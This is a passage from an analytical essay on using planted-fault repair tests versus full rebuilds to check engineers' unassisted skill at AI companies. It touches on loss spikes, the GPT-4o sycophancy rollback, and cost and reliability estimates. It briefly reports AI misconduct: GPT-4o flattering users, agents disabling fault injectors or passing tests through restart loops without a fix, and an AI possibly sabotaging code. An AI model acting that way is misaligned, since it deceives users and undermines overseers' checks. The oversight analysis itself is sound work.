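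Skipping the data stopped the spike, but the explanation this suggested, that the data was bad, was wrong or at best incomplete. Google's team tested it by replaying the same batches from other checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. The data did harm only when the model was in a particular state.

Later teams have found much the same. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches with spikes often contained long repeated sequences. But a sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model, or in the same model after the team reshuffled the data. Filtering out documents with such repetition made spikes less frequent but did not eliminate them.

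Restarting is still a common response. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes pre-training a model with 375 billion parameters. When the loss spiked, the team normally resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went back further. Around step 199,555, for example, the loss rose from 0.9 to about 18, and training restarted from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the replay passed the same point without trouble. About a thousand steps later, the run got stuck again. Software resumed it from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback of another 500 steps got it through.

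Those engineers repaired the run without establishing why it kept failing. They suspect that spikes continued late into training because the learning rate stayed at its peak throughout.

Chen and colleagues provoked loss spikes in small models, with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to look for their causes. One of the two kinds they found, fast spikes from which the loss recovers, resembles PaLM's. Skipping the batch that triggered a fast spike only postponed the next one. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss made the spikes disappear from the loss graph, but the model then learned less well, so someone who checked only the graph would have accepted the repair. Adding adjustable scaling factors to the model's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a reasonable range, greatly reduced these spikes.

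The other kind appears only after long training, and the model doesn't recover. It starts because a common optimizer tends to make the model's scores for possible next tokens all drift in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But most training uses 16-bit numbers with only about eight binary digits of precision. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 2.4, which give them probabilities of 40% and 60%. If both scores drift up by 200, they should become 202 and 202.4. At that size the format can store only whole numbers, so both become 202 and each token gets 50%.

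Training failed earliest when Chen and colleagues calculated the scores with the least precision. It failed later with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and stayed stable in all five runs with 32-bit numbers. This is good evidence about small models, but the researchers used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures, and they caution that the findings may not fully carry over to larger models.

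Jumps in loss may have no single explanation. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) also reports persistent jumps. Tests did not trace them to particular data or to tokenization, and precision made no apparent difference. Moving the normalization layers and lowering an optimizer setting stopped the jumps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several mechanisms that could produce spikes in large runs and treats the choice between them as an open problem.

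Repair has stayed ahead of understanding partly because of cost. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls direct analysis of instability in a large run infeasible because of the expense, and so also uses small models. Some teams have automated the repair instead. When the training software in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the data back into a later batch at random. This saves time, but it also removes an occasion to investigate the cause.

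A team can also understand a problem without repairing it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to unusually repetitive texts, such as one token filling the model's entire context. It also traces regular downward jumps in the loss to duplicates that the training team's sorting method had put at the same place in every data file. Removing the duplicates would have been difficult, so the team left them in. If a test scored only the state of the system, this team would get no credit for its correct diagnosis.

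### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI installed an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

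After completing the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one that OpenAI published on 2 May, which he compared to a good outage report (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI called even its longer explanation only an "early assessment". It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

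If that is right, bisection would not have explained the failure. Suppose three changes each add 4 points to a model's flattery score, and users object when it exceeds 10. Any two changes give a score of 8, but all three give 12. Bisection would identify whichever change came last as the cause, although removing any one of the three brings the score back to 8. An engineer could pass a repair test by removing the last change without learning how the three interact.

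OpenAI was right to roll back first. But the successful rollback showed only that it still had the old model and could install it. It could have done this without understanding how rewards shape a model's behaviour, which its engineers needed to understand before they could write a better update.

### Why a broken system holds most of its answers

OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o, a working model it could return to. Engineers have a similar working reference in most repairs, and this is the main reason a repair reveals less about understanding than a rebuild does. Most of a broken system still works, and engineers can use the working parts to infer how the broken part should behave.

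In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) made this point by satirizing his own field. He imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with the methods they used on cells. They would get a large supply of identical working radios, remove parts one at a time or shoot the radios with metal particles, and record which damage stopped the music. Whoever found the wire to the aerial would name it and declare it essential.

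Their catalogue would sometimes be enough for a repair. If a part is red in working radios but black and burnt-smelling in the broken one, they could replace it with a red one without knowing what it does. But the radio also has tunable parts, and a badly tuned one looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one, so neither comparing appearances nor removing parts would reveal the fault. Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix such a radio because a circuit diagram records what each part does and the values it should have. His own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its diagram.

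A training stack has many parts like these. For example, a learning rate of 0.003 looks as plausible as one of 0.0003, and the program runs with either.

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of the joke in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose a processor used in early home computers and game consoles because engineers understand it completely. In an exact simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

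Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. A transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and that game happens to need the circuit in a way the others don't. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding of a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" grossly misleading. Breaking a part shows whether a particular behaviour depends on it, but not what the part does or why the designer included it.

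Almost 45% of the transistors seemed unnecessary when removed, but the test checked only whether those three games started. Similarly, an AI company that plants a fault in part of a system and sees no change in its usual measurements can't conclude that the part is useless, or that engineers can leave it broken without doing harm.

Jonas and Kording take from Lazebnik the idea that people understand a system when they can fix it. They add a stricter standard for understanding one part, which is being able to describe its inputs, outputs and workings well enough to replace it with something they made themselves. The burnt component shows why the first standard is too weak when a copy is available. Meeting the second standard is close to rebuilding a single part.

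Planted faults are less likely to expose gaps in engineers' knowledge when the engineers can look up the right answer. Suppose a training stack contains 1,000 design choices, and the engineers could no longer make 100 of them correctly on their own. A planted fault that spoils one choice at random has a 10% chance of hitting one of those 100, and ten such faults have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of hitting at least one. If the engineers can look up the right answer 95% of the time, in an earlier version, a healthy machine or the records of an old run, each fault has only a 0.5% chance of exposing a gap, and ten faults have about a 5% chance. In a rebuild without those sources, the engineers would have to make all 1,000 choices themselves, including the 100 they could no longer make correctly.

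Comparison is an effective way to find faults. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. It tests each part against a reference that doesn't come from the code under test, such as the original model's files or an independent version of the same calculation. Across three training frameworks and five models, the system helped find 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

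One check compares the gradients from a single training step. If g is the gradient from the software under test and g_ref the one from the reference, the relative error is

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If g_ref is (3, 4) and g is (3, 4.5), then s = 0.5/5 = 0.1. The check fails if s is more than four times the error that ordinary noise produces. With noise of 0.02 the limit is 0.08, so this example fails. Wen and colleagues calculate s separately for each component of the model, so a failure also shows roughly where the fault is. Somebody could use the result to find a broken attention layer with little idea of how attention works.

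The check is weaker for a complete training run because the system has no earlier run to compare it with. It checks only that the run followed its recipe and stayed stable to the end. People rebuilding a system would lack an earlier run to compare with much more often.

Engineers in a real outage can use old versions and healthy machines, so a repair test that allows both is realistic. But it measures only whether they can repair a system when most of it still works.

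### What a repair and a rebuild each use

Understanding an AI system involves several kinds of knowledge, and the two exercises draw on them to different degrees:

| Kind of knowledge | Does a repair test use it? | Does a full rebuild use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-to-symptom links | Yes, heavily | Only for the builders' own mistakes |
| System structure | Yes, if the symptom appears far from the fault | Yes, but for the new system |
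| Causal prediction: what a change would do | Only if trial and error is too slow | Yes, for choices that are expensive to try |
| Reasons for design choices | Seldom | Yes, unless the builders copy a recipe |
| Order of construction | Seldom | Yes |
| Tacit skill: judgment that people can't fully put into words | Sometimes | Yes |
| Knowing what correct output looks like | Seldom, because working parts show it | Yes |

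Repair tests are best at showing whether people know which faults cause which symptoms, and may reveal more about this than a rebuild would. Careful builders might make few mistakes and so see few symptoms, whereas a tester can choose which faults people see. Two faults with the same symptom make a good test. For example, the loss could spike in one training run because a text repeats a single token thousands of times, and in another because the learning rate is too high. An engineer who inspects the batch before acting can tell the two faults apart.

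To test knowledge of a system's structure, the tester has to put the fault in a different part of the system from its symptom. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, called a template, that marks who is speaking. If the data pipeline uses a slightly different template from the serving stack, training can look normal while the finished model answers badly. Wen and colleagues check for this mismatch because it needn't cause an error. The engineer has to trace the poor answers from the serving stack back to the data in the pipeline. The organisers could also rule out help from the system's owners, as Google does in its reverse-engineering class.

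A successful repair can leave causal prediction untested because trial and error can also fix the problem. The software that resumed the K2-Horizon run more than forty times made no predictions. A tester could give engineers the records up to the first failed restart and ask how far back they would go and what they would expect to see if they were right. Google's exercise of damaging a search cluster also tests prediction well, since participants have to commit to a prediction before they see the result. An exercise based on the rounding problem needs fewer resources. The tester asks which of two copies of a small model, one 32-bit and one 16-bit, will get worse when 200 is added to every token's score, and then makes the change in both.

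Engineers' understanding of the reasons for design choices is harder to test. If a tester changes a setting, engineers can restore the old value without knowing why anyone chose it. The tester therefore needs a fault that restoring the old value would not fix.

*K2-Horizon* describes a good model for such an exercise. Its monitoring software restarts a run from an earlier checkpoint if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once. These thresholds suited a run whose normal loss was about 0.88. When the team switched to a different mixture of data, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, although nothing was wrong. Under the old thresholds, one noisy step above 1.2 could then trigger a needless rollback. The report says that engineers must adjust the thresholds if the normal loss shifts. A tester could change the data and leave the monitor's settings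 alone. The engineers would then find no better value in the monitor's history and would have to work out what 0.97 was for.

A rebuild only partly tests whether people know such reasons. Many teams add a penalty called z-loss to training, which PaLM's developers introduced to stop the scores from growing. The penalty is λ(log Z)², where Z is the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens, z_j is the score for token j, and λ is a small constant such as 0.0001. If every score rises by 200, log Z also rises by 200 and the penalty by about 4, even though the probabilities haven't changed. Builders could copy the penalty from a published recipe without knowing its purpose. The tester also shouldn't expect them to explain fully why it works, since engineers had used z-loss for years before Chen and colleagues proposed that it works at least partly by limiting rounding errors.

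The order of construction matters when people need one part to make another, and circular dependencies cause the most trouble. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, so a new model may depend on an older one. A company that had lost its older models would have to get those answers from people again or find another way to start. Repairs rarely raise this problem because the older model is still stored.

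The simplest planted fault is a complete shutdown of an isolated copy of the system, after which people have to restart everything in the right order. This tests whether they can start finished parts, which is easier than making them. A harder version deletes the optimizer's running averages from every checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team once continued from the parameters alone, raising the learning rate gradually to its full value over 1,000 steps. Engineers who resume immediately at the full rate may wreck the run. The tester could also remove the older model that writes the training answers and ask for a plan to replace it.

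Before OpenAI launched a bad update, some expert testers used tacit skill to notice a real problem that they could not define. They said that the model "felt" slightly off, but did not identify flattery as the problem. The automatic evaluations and user trials looked good, so OpenAI launched the update, and later said that this was the wrong call.

A repair test that requires a written explanation would penalise people like these. The tester could instead show engineers several models or training records, one of which has a subtle fault, and ask which they would stop. With five options, a guess would be right 20% of the time, but three correct guesses in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. This test would still not measure the practical part of the skill, such as knowing which experiment is worth a week of computing, and a rebuild requires hundreds of such decisions.

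A working system helps engineers most with knowing what correct output looks like. They can compare a faulty machine with a good one or rely on an evaluation someone else wrote. A successful repair may therefore not test whether they can recognize correct output on their own. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery before the launch, so its good scores on other evaluations gave false reassurance.

To test this knowledge, the tester has to break the trusted reference program as well. Suppose two chips process 100 and 300 tokens, with average losses of 2 and 1. The correct average is (100 × 2 + 300 × 1)/400 = 1.25. A program that averages the two averages gets 1.5, because it gives each of the first chip's tokens three times as much weight as each of the second's. If the tester puts the same mistake into the reference program, both programs give 1.5, and engineers can find the fault only if they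 know how to calculate the loss themselves.

### When a rebuild tests too little

A successful rebuild can also leave some understanding untested, because the builders choose the design. A team could avoid the rounding problem by calculating all the scores with 32-bit numbers, which Chen and colleagues describe as the most direct solution but also the most resource-intensive. The new system would train reliably without anyone having shown that they understood the safeguards in the old one.

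People rebuilding in a hurry should use methods they know. The K2-Horizon team also relied on past experience when it left out pipeline parallelism, a method of dividing a model's layers among chips. An earlier project had found that idle time outweighed the method's benefits.

But the company might have wanted to learn whether its staff understood the system that AI built. Suppose AI has written a scheduler that cuts training time by 20% by a method none of the engineers can explain. The team replaces it with a plain one, training takes 25% longer, and the rebuild succeeds. The company has learned that it could manage without the AI-built scheduler with a tolerable slowdown, but not whether anyone could find a mistake in the scheduler it still uses every day. If that scheduler occasionally dropped a batch of data, the rebuild would give nobody a reason to look at it, whereas in a repair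 test the company could plant a fault in that code.

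## How should a repair test be run, and how far can it replace a full rebuild?

Repair tests and rebuilds can reveal different weaknesses in engineers' understanding, but a company can't afford to rebuild a frontier system often. How far repair tests can replace rebuilds depends on how well the company runs them and what share of lost skills they reveal.

### A proposed protocol

This protocol is a proposal based on the evidence about drills and planted faults. Nobody seems to have tried all of it together, and its numbers are only a reasonable place to start.

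The company sets up an isolated copy of a small training and serving stack, where a mistake can't harm users. Willison's *nanochat* describes a complete stack of the same name by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which covers training, inference and a web interface in about 8,000 lines of code. An engineer could read all of nanochat in a few days, which nobody could do with a large company's code. A cut-down version of the company's own stack would be a better choice than nanochat, because the company wants to know whether its engineers still understand their own system.

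The test lasts 20 working days. Five engineers take turns working one-day shifts in random order, so the team can't leave the hard faults to its best member.

The engineer on duty has no AI access from the start of the day, before the organisers plant a fault. The ban covers chat models, coding assistants and automatic diagnosis, but not ordinary documentation or debugging tools. This way, the test measures what the engineer can do without AI. If the organisers cut access only when a fault appeared, they would reveal that there was one.

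Alerts arrive without warning, three on some days and none on others, so engineers have to notice problems as well as solve them, unlike the pilots who knew which emergency was coming. The engineers still know that a test is under way, but the company could make it more of a surprise by spreading the 20 days over several months.

People outside the tested team plant the faults, because team members would tend to choose faults that their colleagues already understand and might accidentally reveal something. The planters make a long list and draw 20 faults from it at random, as testers did under MIL-STD-471A. Three are crashes that software normally recovers from, five are crashes that need judgment, six are silent training faults and six are silent losses of quality in serving. Real failures are mostly crashes, so the overall score won't predict how well the team would do in an ordinary week.

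The faults should be defects that someone can correct. *SREGym* criticises benchmarks that use chaos-engineering tools to create symptoms such as dropped packets, because the only fix is to switch off the tool. In two earlier benchmarks, AI agents could find the fault-planting program and disable it. In one of them, a loop that kept restarting programs could clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. The organisers should therefore hide their tools and try a restart script on every fault beforehand. If the script clears a fault that is supposed to need diagnosis, they should replace that fault.

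A repair test should also include harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. *SREGym* added such disturbances to tests of AI agents, and every combination of agent and model became worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, sometimes ignoring evidence they had already found of the real cause. People may not make the same mistake, but a test in which the fault is the only anomaly can't show whether they do.

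Five further trials contain no fault at all. They are included to catch engineers who assume that every alert means something is broken and change settings until the alert stops. Such cases are hard to design; *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, requires them to look suspicious enough to set off an alert but prove definitely harmless when investigated. For example, Thai words in replies could be a sign of the sampling error Anthropic had in 2025, but they are harmless if the organisers' artificial users have started writing in Thai. The right response is to find that out and leave the sampling code alone.

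The organisers forbid rollback in ten of the 20 fault trials, because otherwise an engineer could pass every trial by restoring an old version. They allow it in the other ten because the company also needs to know whether its engineers can roll back in an outage.

Before making a permanent fix, the engineer writes down the cause and predicts what the fix will change. The engineer may roll back first where the rules allow it. Writing the answer before the fix guards against lucky repairs, which were common among the agents in *SREGym*. Agents with a wrong diagnosis still fixed the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the disturbances. Sometimes the agent had matched a symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes it corrected its diagnosis while working. Correcting a diagnosis this way is legitimate, so engineers should be able to revise their written answers as long as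 they keep the earlier versions.

Two people grade each answer against a checklist. *SREGym* uses nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects extend. An answer needs at least 7/9 to pass, so it fails if it gets any one of these three entirely wrong.

A few days later, the same engineer faces a changed version of the fault. Suppose the original made the serving software drop the decimal point from the temperature, turning 0.7 into 7. The changed version could do the same to top-p, a setting that limits which tokens the engine can choose. At 0.9, the engine chooses among the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, but at 9 there is no restriction, so a strange token appears now and then. Someone who understood the first fault would have a good chance of recognising the second, although the symptom is different. Other changed versions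 should keep the symptom but have a new cause, to catch people who have memorised a fix.

Engineers get up to four hours for each fault, one hour for each changed version and two hours for each trial without a fault. They succeed on a fault only if they explain it, repair it and then handle the changed version. Running out of time counts as a failure. The organisers also report how many faults people repaired but could not explain, because some good engineers can't put their judgment into words.

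### What it would cost

The engineers' time would cost far more than the chips:

| Work | Assumption | Engineer-days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the isolated copy | A small stack that already runs | 10 |
| Engineers on duty | One person for 20 days | 20 |
| Planting 20 faults | One day each, including checks | 20 |
| Planting 20 changed versions | Half a day each | 10 |
| Preparing five trials without a fault | Half a day each | 2.5 |
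| Grading 45 written answers | Two people, half an hour each per answer | 5.5 |
| Total | | 68 |

Nanochat gives an idea of the computing cost. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that he could train a model slightly better than GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, for about $73 (about 24 GPU-hours at $3 each). nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* shows that the time had fallen to 2.76 hours by early February 2026. Smaller runs take about five minutes, according to a guide on Mintlify.

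If the company reserves such a machine for 20 eight-hour days, it uses 20 × 8 × 8 = 1,280 chip-hours. Comparing a healthy five-minute run with an altered one for each of the 45 cases takes another 60 chip-hours. The six silent training faults and their changed versions may need full-length runs to confirm that they do harm, which adds 12 × 24.3 ≈ 290 chip-hours. The total is about 1,630 chip-hours, or $4,900. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, staff time costs $68,000.

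These are rough guesses. A company's own stack might need ten times as much computing, and its engineers might cost several times as much, but the test would still be thousands of times cheaper than a frontier training run. Testing a second team with the same faults would take only about 31 engineer-days, including an hour to reset each case, but the first team would have to keep the faults secret.

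### Letting AI plan the faults

Planting the faults and their changed versions takes 30 of the 68 engineer-days, so a company would be tempted to give that work to AI. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025) describe ChaosEater in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*. ChaosEater uses language models to plan and run fault-injection experiments and then improve the software. It works with Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines.

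ChaosEater first chooses measurements of normal behaviour, such as the number of running copies of a program, and writes scripts to check them. It then invents a failure scenario, injects the faults and runs the scripts. If a script fails, ChaosEater looks for the cause, changes the system's configuration and repeats the experiment until every script passes.

Kikuta and colleagues tested ChaosEater five times on each of two systems with known weaknesses. One was a web server configured never to restart after a crash. The other was an online sock shop with 29 configuration files and only one copy of the program behind its front page. ChaosEater corrected the web server in all five runs and the shop in four. A run cost $0.21 and took 11 minutes for the server, and cost $0.84 and took 25 minutes for the shop.

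Two outside engineers and three language models graded one cycle for each system and gave every phase at least 3 out of 5, which the scale defined as positive. These scores are modest evidence of quality. Kikuta and colleagues had no figures for how long people would take, though people seem unlikely to match 84 cents. They used models from 2024, and newer ones could probably handle more complicated systems.

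ChaosEater makes the repair itself, so it doesn't test whether people can. A company could use only the planning half and leave the repair to its engineers. But ChaosEater takes its faults from Chaos Mesh, one of the tools that *SREGym* criticises for creating symptoms instead of defects. Creating most of the silent faults in this protocol would require a planner that could alter the training or serving code.

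The larger problem with using AI to write the faults is that the examiners would come to depend on it. If nobody at the company can devise a convincing fault without AI, the company has already lost a skill it wanted to test, and an AI-written test would hide the loss. If the model also wrote the stack, it could leave out of the test the same kinds of mistakes it makes in its own code. And a company that tests its engineers partly because it doesn't fully trust its models would be relying on those models to choose the faults.

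Part of the risk is easy to control. *ScenarioForge* (2026), a system for creating cybersecurity exercises, accepts what a language model writes only after checks. This is sensible, because a frontier model working without the system produced at most 41 working builds in 50 attempts. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) limits AI more strictly, keeping the facts of the incident in a structured model and using AI to write only selected pieces of text. In a repair test, people could similarly choose the fault and the correct answer and have AI write the complaints from imaginary users.

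Running a fault shows that it works, but a person still has to judge whether it tests useful knowledge. As a compromise, people could devise ten faults without AI, and AI could draft the other ten. AI could also draft the changed versions, much as *SIR-Bench* used it to expand 129 cases into 794. If the team repaired all ten AI-drafted faults but only five of the human ones, the company would have good reason to suspect that the AI-drafted faults were too easy. A smaller gap could be due to chance.

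### How much a perfect score shows

Suppose the team succeeds on all 20 faults, and let R be the true chance that one of its engineers succeeds on a fault from the planters' list. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The 95% lower limit is the value of R at which this chance is only 5%:

R = 0.05^(1/n)

If the team repairs all 20 faults, the lower limit on its true success rate is 86%, because with a lower rate it would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. For ten faults, the limit is only 74%. To reach 95%, the team would have to repair 59 faults without a failure, as Quality Digest also calculates, which is almost three times as many as 20.

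One or two failures lower the limit considerably. The tables in Collins (2010), *Binomial Distribution*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, give a lower limit of 78% for 19 successes in 20 and 72% for 18. The evidence for each class of fault is much weaker. If the team succeeds on all six silent training faults, the limit is 61%, and if it succeeds on all three crashes that software normally recovers from, the limit is 37%. Five correct answers in the five trials without a fault give a limit of 55%, so those trials discourage guessing but are too few to measure well how often people raise false alarms.

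A company shouldn't require a perfect score either. A team with a true success rate of 90% would score 20 out of 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the pass mark were 18, that team would pass 68% of the time, while a team with a 70% success rate would pass less than 4% of the time.

The limit applies only to faults like those on the list. Drawing more faults from that list wouldn't cover failures that the people who plant the faults can't imagine, just as more demonstrations wouldn't have shown the military how slow field repairs were. The trials also aren't fully independent, because the same engineers take part in several and learn as they go.

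### Partial tests of safety valves

Industrial safety engineers have long had to decide how far a partial test can replace a full one. An emergency shutdown valve on a pipeline stays open for years and must close if something goes wrong. It might be stuck without anybody knowing. Closing it fully would reveal this, but may mean shutting down the plant. Many operators therefore also do partial tests, in which they close the valve by perhaps 15% and open it again. This shows that the valve can move, but not that it would close completely or stop a leak.

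The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a way to calculate the chance that such a device would fail when needed. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies it to a valve, using illustrative figures. The valve fails at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant tests it fully every four years. A failure is equally likely at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for two years on average. The valve would therefore be out of order about 0.016 × 4/2 = 3.2% of the time.

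Partial tests can reveal faults that occur at a rate of 0.009 a year. If the plant runs these tests every three months, those faults contribute 0.009 × 0.25/2 ≈ 0.1%. The other faults, which occur at a rate of 0.007 a year, still contribute 0.007 × 4/2 = 1.4%. The total is about 1.5%, less than half the original figure. Even if the plant ran partial tests every hour, the total would not fall below 1.4%.

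A company could think about repair tests and rebuilds in the same way. Let r be the rate per year at which its engineers lose some ability they would need to rebuild the system. Repair tests reveal a share c of these losses and take place every p years, while full rebuilds reveal all of them and take place every f years. The average chance that the company has an undetected loss is then about

c·r·p/2 + (1 − c)·r·f/2

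Suppose r is 0.2, c is 0.6, and the company runs repair tests every three months and a full rebuild every three years. The first term is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25/2 = 1.5%, and the second is 0.4 × 0.2 × 3/2 = 12%, for a total of 13.5%. With rebuilds alone, the figure would be 30%.

The formula is accurate only when the results are small, as HSE warns. It can count a second loss even though the company has already lost the ability, so it makes the risk look too high. A more exact calculation reduces the figures but leads to the same conclusions:

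| Repair tests | Share of losses they reveal (c) | Full rebuild | Simple formula | More exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Every 3 years | 30% | 25% |
| Every 3 months | 60% | Every 3 years | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| Every month | 60% | Every 3 years | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Every 3 months | 80% | Every 3 years | 8% | 7.6% |
| Every 3 months | 60% | Every 7 years | 29.5% | 25% |
| Every 3 months | 30% | Every 7 years | 50% | 37% |

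Tripling the number of repair tests lowers the risk by only one percentage point, because quarterly tests already find most of the losses they can reveal fairly soon. Most of the remaining risk comes from losses they can't reveal. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% lowers the risk by about five percentage points. A company should therefore spend extra money on new kinds of faults, such as a broken reference program or a monitor whose limits no longer suit the data, before repeating the old ones more often.

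Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, describe two reasons for adding partial tests. An operator can keep the old schedule of full tests and reduce the risk, or do full tests less often and save money at the same risk. In the table, quarterly repair tests would let the company wait seven years between rebuilds instead of three without increasing the risk. But this holds only if the coverage is 60%. If it is 30%, the longer schedule raises the risk from 25% to 37%, and the company could not detect this from its repair tests.

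Full tests also need to be much more frequent than emergencies, or a company will often discover only in an emergency that its engineers have lost their unassisted skills. If it expects to need those skills about once in five years, a rebuild every seven years will often come too late.

### Where the comparison with valves fails

Replacing a stuck valve restores almost all of its function, but an engineer who has forgotten how to choose a learning rate may need months of practice to relearn it. The formula doesn't count those months, when the company knows about the lost skill but hasn't yet recovered it.

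Losses of skill also come in groups. Three experts may leave together, or a whole team may start using a better AI model in the same week. A constant rate of 0.2 a year would spread these losses evenly, so the risk just after such a change could be much higher than the formula indicates. The company should hold an extra test then instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

Repairing a planted fault probably makes an engineer better at repair, whereas partly closing a valve to test it may wear it out. Regular tests could therefore reduce the loss of the skills they cover, but they could also draw attention away from the skills they don't cover. Rausand and Lundteigen similarly warn that if an operator uses partial valve tests to postpone full ones, the failures that only full tests reveal may become more common.

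Even a full test may miss something. In *Testing and Maintenance*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a test that reveals every hidden failure as an ideal that is often unrealistic, whereas *Probability of failure on demand of safety systems* treats a system as good as new after a full test and overhaul. A rebuild is certainly not a perfect test, because the builders can avoid parts of the old design that they don't understand. If rebuilds miss a tenth of the losses and r is 0.2, the missed losses build up at 0.02 a year. After ten years, there would be an 18% chance of at least one loss that neither exercise had revealed.

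### Estimating the coverage

Nobody knows c or r for engineers at an AI company. The values in the table are invented, and Rausand and Lundteigen point out that even a perfect formula can't make up for an unrealistic coverage figure.

They suggest calculating the figure from the separate ways a valve can fail. For each kind of failure, they multiply its share of all dangerous failures by the chance that the partial test would reveal it, then add the results. In their example, 32% of failures prevent the valve from starting to move and 16% delay its start, and a partial test reveals all of these. Another 24% make the valve close too slowly, and the test reveals 70% of them. It reveals none of the rest. The total is 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 65%. They then multiply this by 0.89, a judgment of how far the test's results can be trusted, and get about 58%.

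A company could make a similar list of skills, with a high chance of detection for linking symptoms to faults and a low one for deciding the order of construction. Valve operators can look up their weights in databases of past failures, but a company would have to guess its weights, because no company has published records of which skills its engineers lose.

Paired exercises would give better evidence. Several teams would each take a repair test and do a small rebuild of both stacks without AI, all within a few weeks. Half the teams would start with the repair test and half with the rebuild, because each exercise could teach people something useful for the other. Graders would score both exercises against the same list of skills.

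Suppose the rebuilds reveal ten lost skills, and the repair tests had revealed six of them. The estimate of c is then 60%, but the 95% lower limit in Collins's table is only 30%. A company that relied on the estimate could easily end up in the last row of the table of schedules. Raising the lower limit to 50% would take about 80 lost skills if the proportion stayed at 60%, so companies would probably have to combine their results.

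The estimate would also tend to be too high for a full rebuild of a frontier system, because it leaves out any lost skill that both the repair test and the small rebuild miss. For example, neither would reveal that people had forgotten how to keep thousands of chips working together.

The company could estimate r, the yearly rate of skill loss, by testing the same skills a year later. If engineers had kept 16 of 20, the estimate would be about 20%, but by Collins's table the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. In the first year or two, these tests would mainly show whether the risk was very large or fairly small.

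If three engineers need four weeks for a small rebuild, it takes 60 engineer-days, slightly less than a repair test with new faults. Four repair tests a year would take more engineer time than one repair test and one small rebuild. A company that has done neither should probably start with one of each, since that would give it a first idea of what its repair tests miss.

### When a full rebuild is still needed

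A full rebuild is hardest to avoid when a company can no longer trust its own system. If it suspects that an AI model has put deliberate flaws throughout its code, it can't rely on old versions or healthy machines as references. Its engineers would have to rewrite the important parts from sources they trust, and success at repairing planted faults is weak evidence that they could.

A company would also need a rebuild to support a claim that its staff could build a frontier model without AI. Repair tests leave too many of the builders' skills untested to establish such a claim, though they can disprove it, because people who can't recognise a broken training run are unlikely to manage a new one. A small rebuild is better evidence, but it only shows that staff can build a small system.

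A company that doesn't know the coverage of its repair tests shouldn't use them to postpone a rebuild it would otherwise have done. Nor should it if most of the people who built the last system have left, because the loss rate is then probably higher than in the past. But a company that would never have paid for a rebuild can reduce its risk with repair tests even if their coverage is poor, and it can start them next month.

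As a middle option between a small rebuild and a full one, a company could replace its frontier stack piece by piece. One year, engineers without AI would write a new data pipeline from a description of what it must do, without seeing the old code. The next year they would do the same for the scheduler or the inference engine. They would run each new part with the real system, and so meet some of the problems of scale without training an entire frontier model for the exercise. After several years, engineers would have rebuilt every major part, but the company would still need a full rebuild, or at least a complete one on a fairly large cluster, to test whether they could start with nothing and make all the parts work together.
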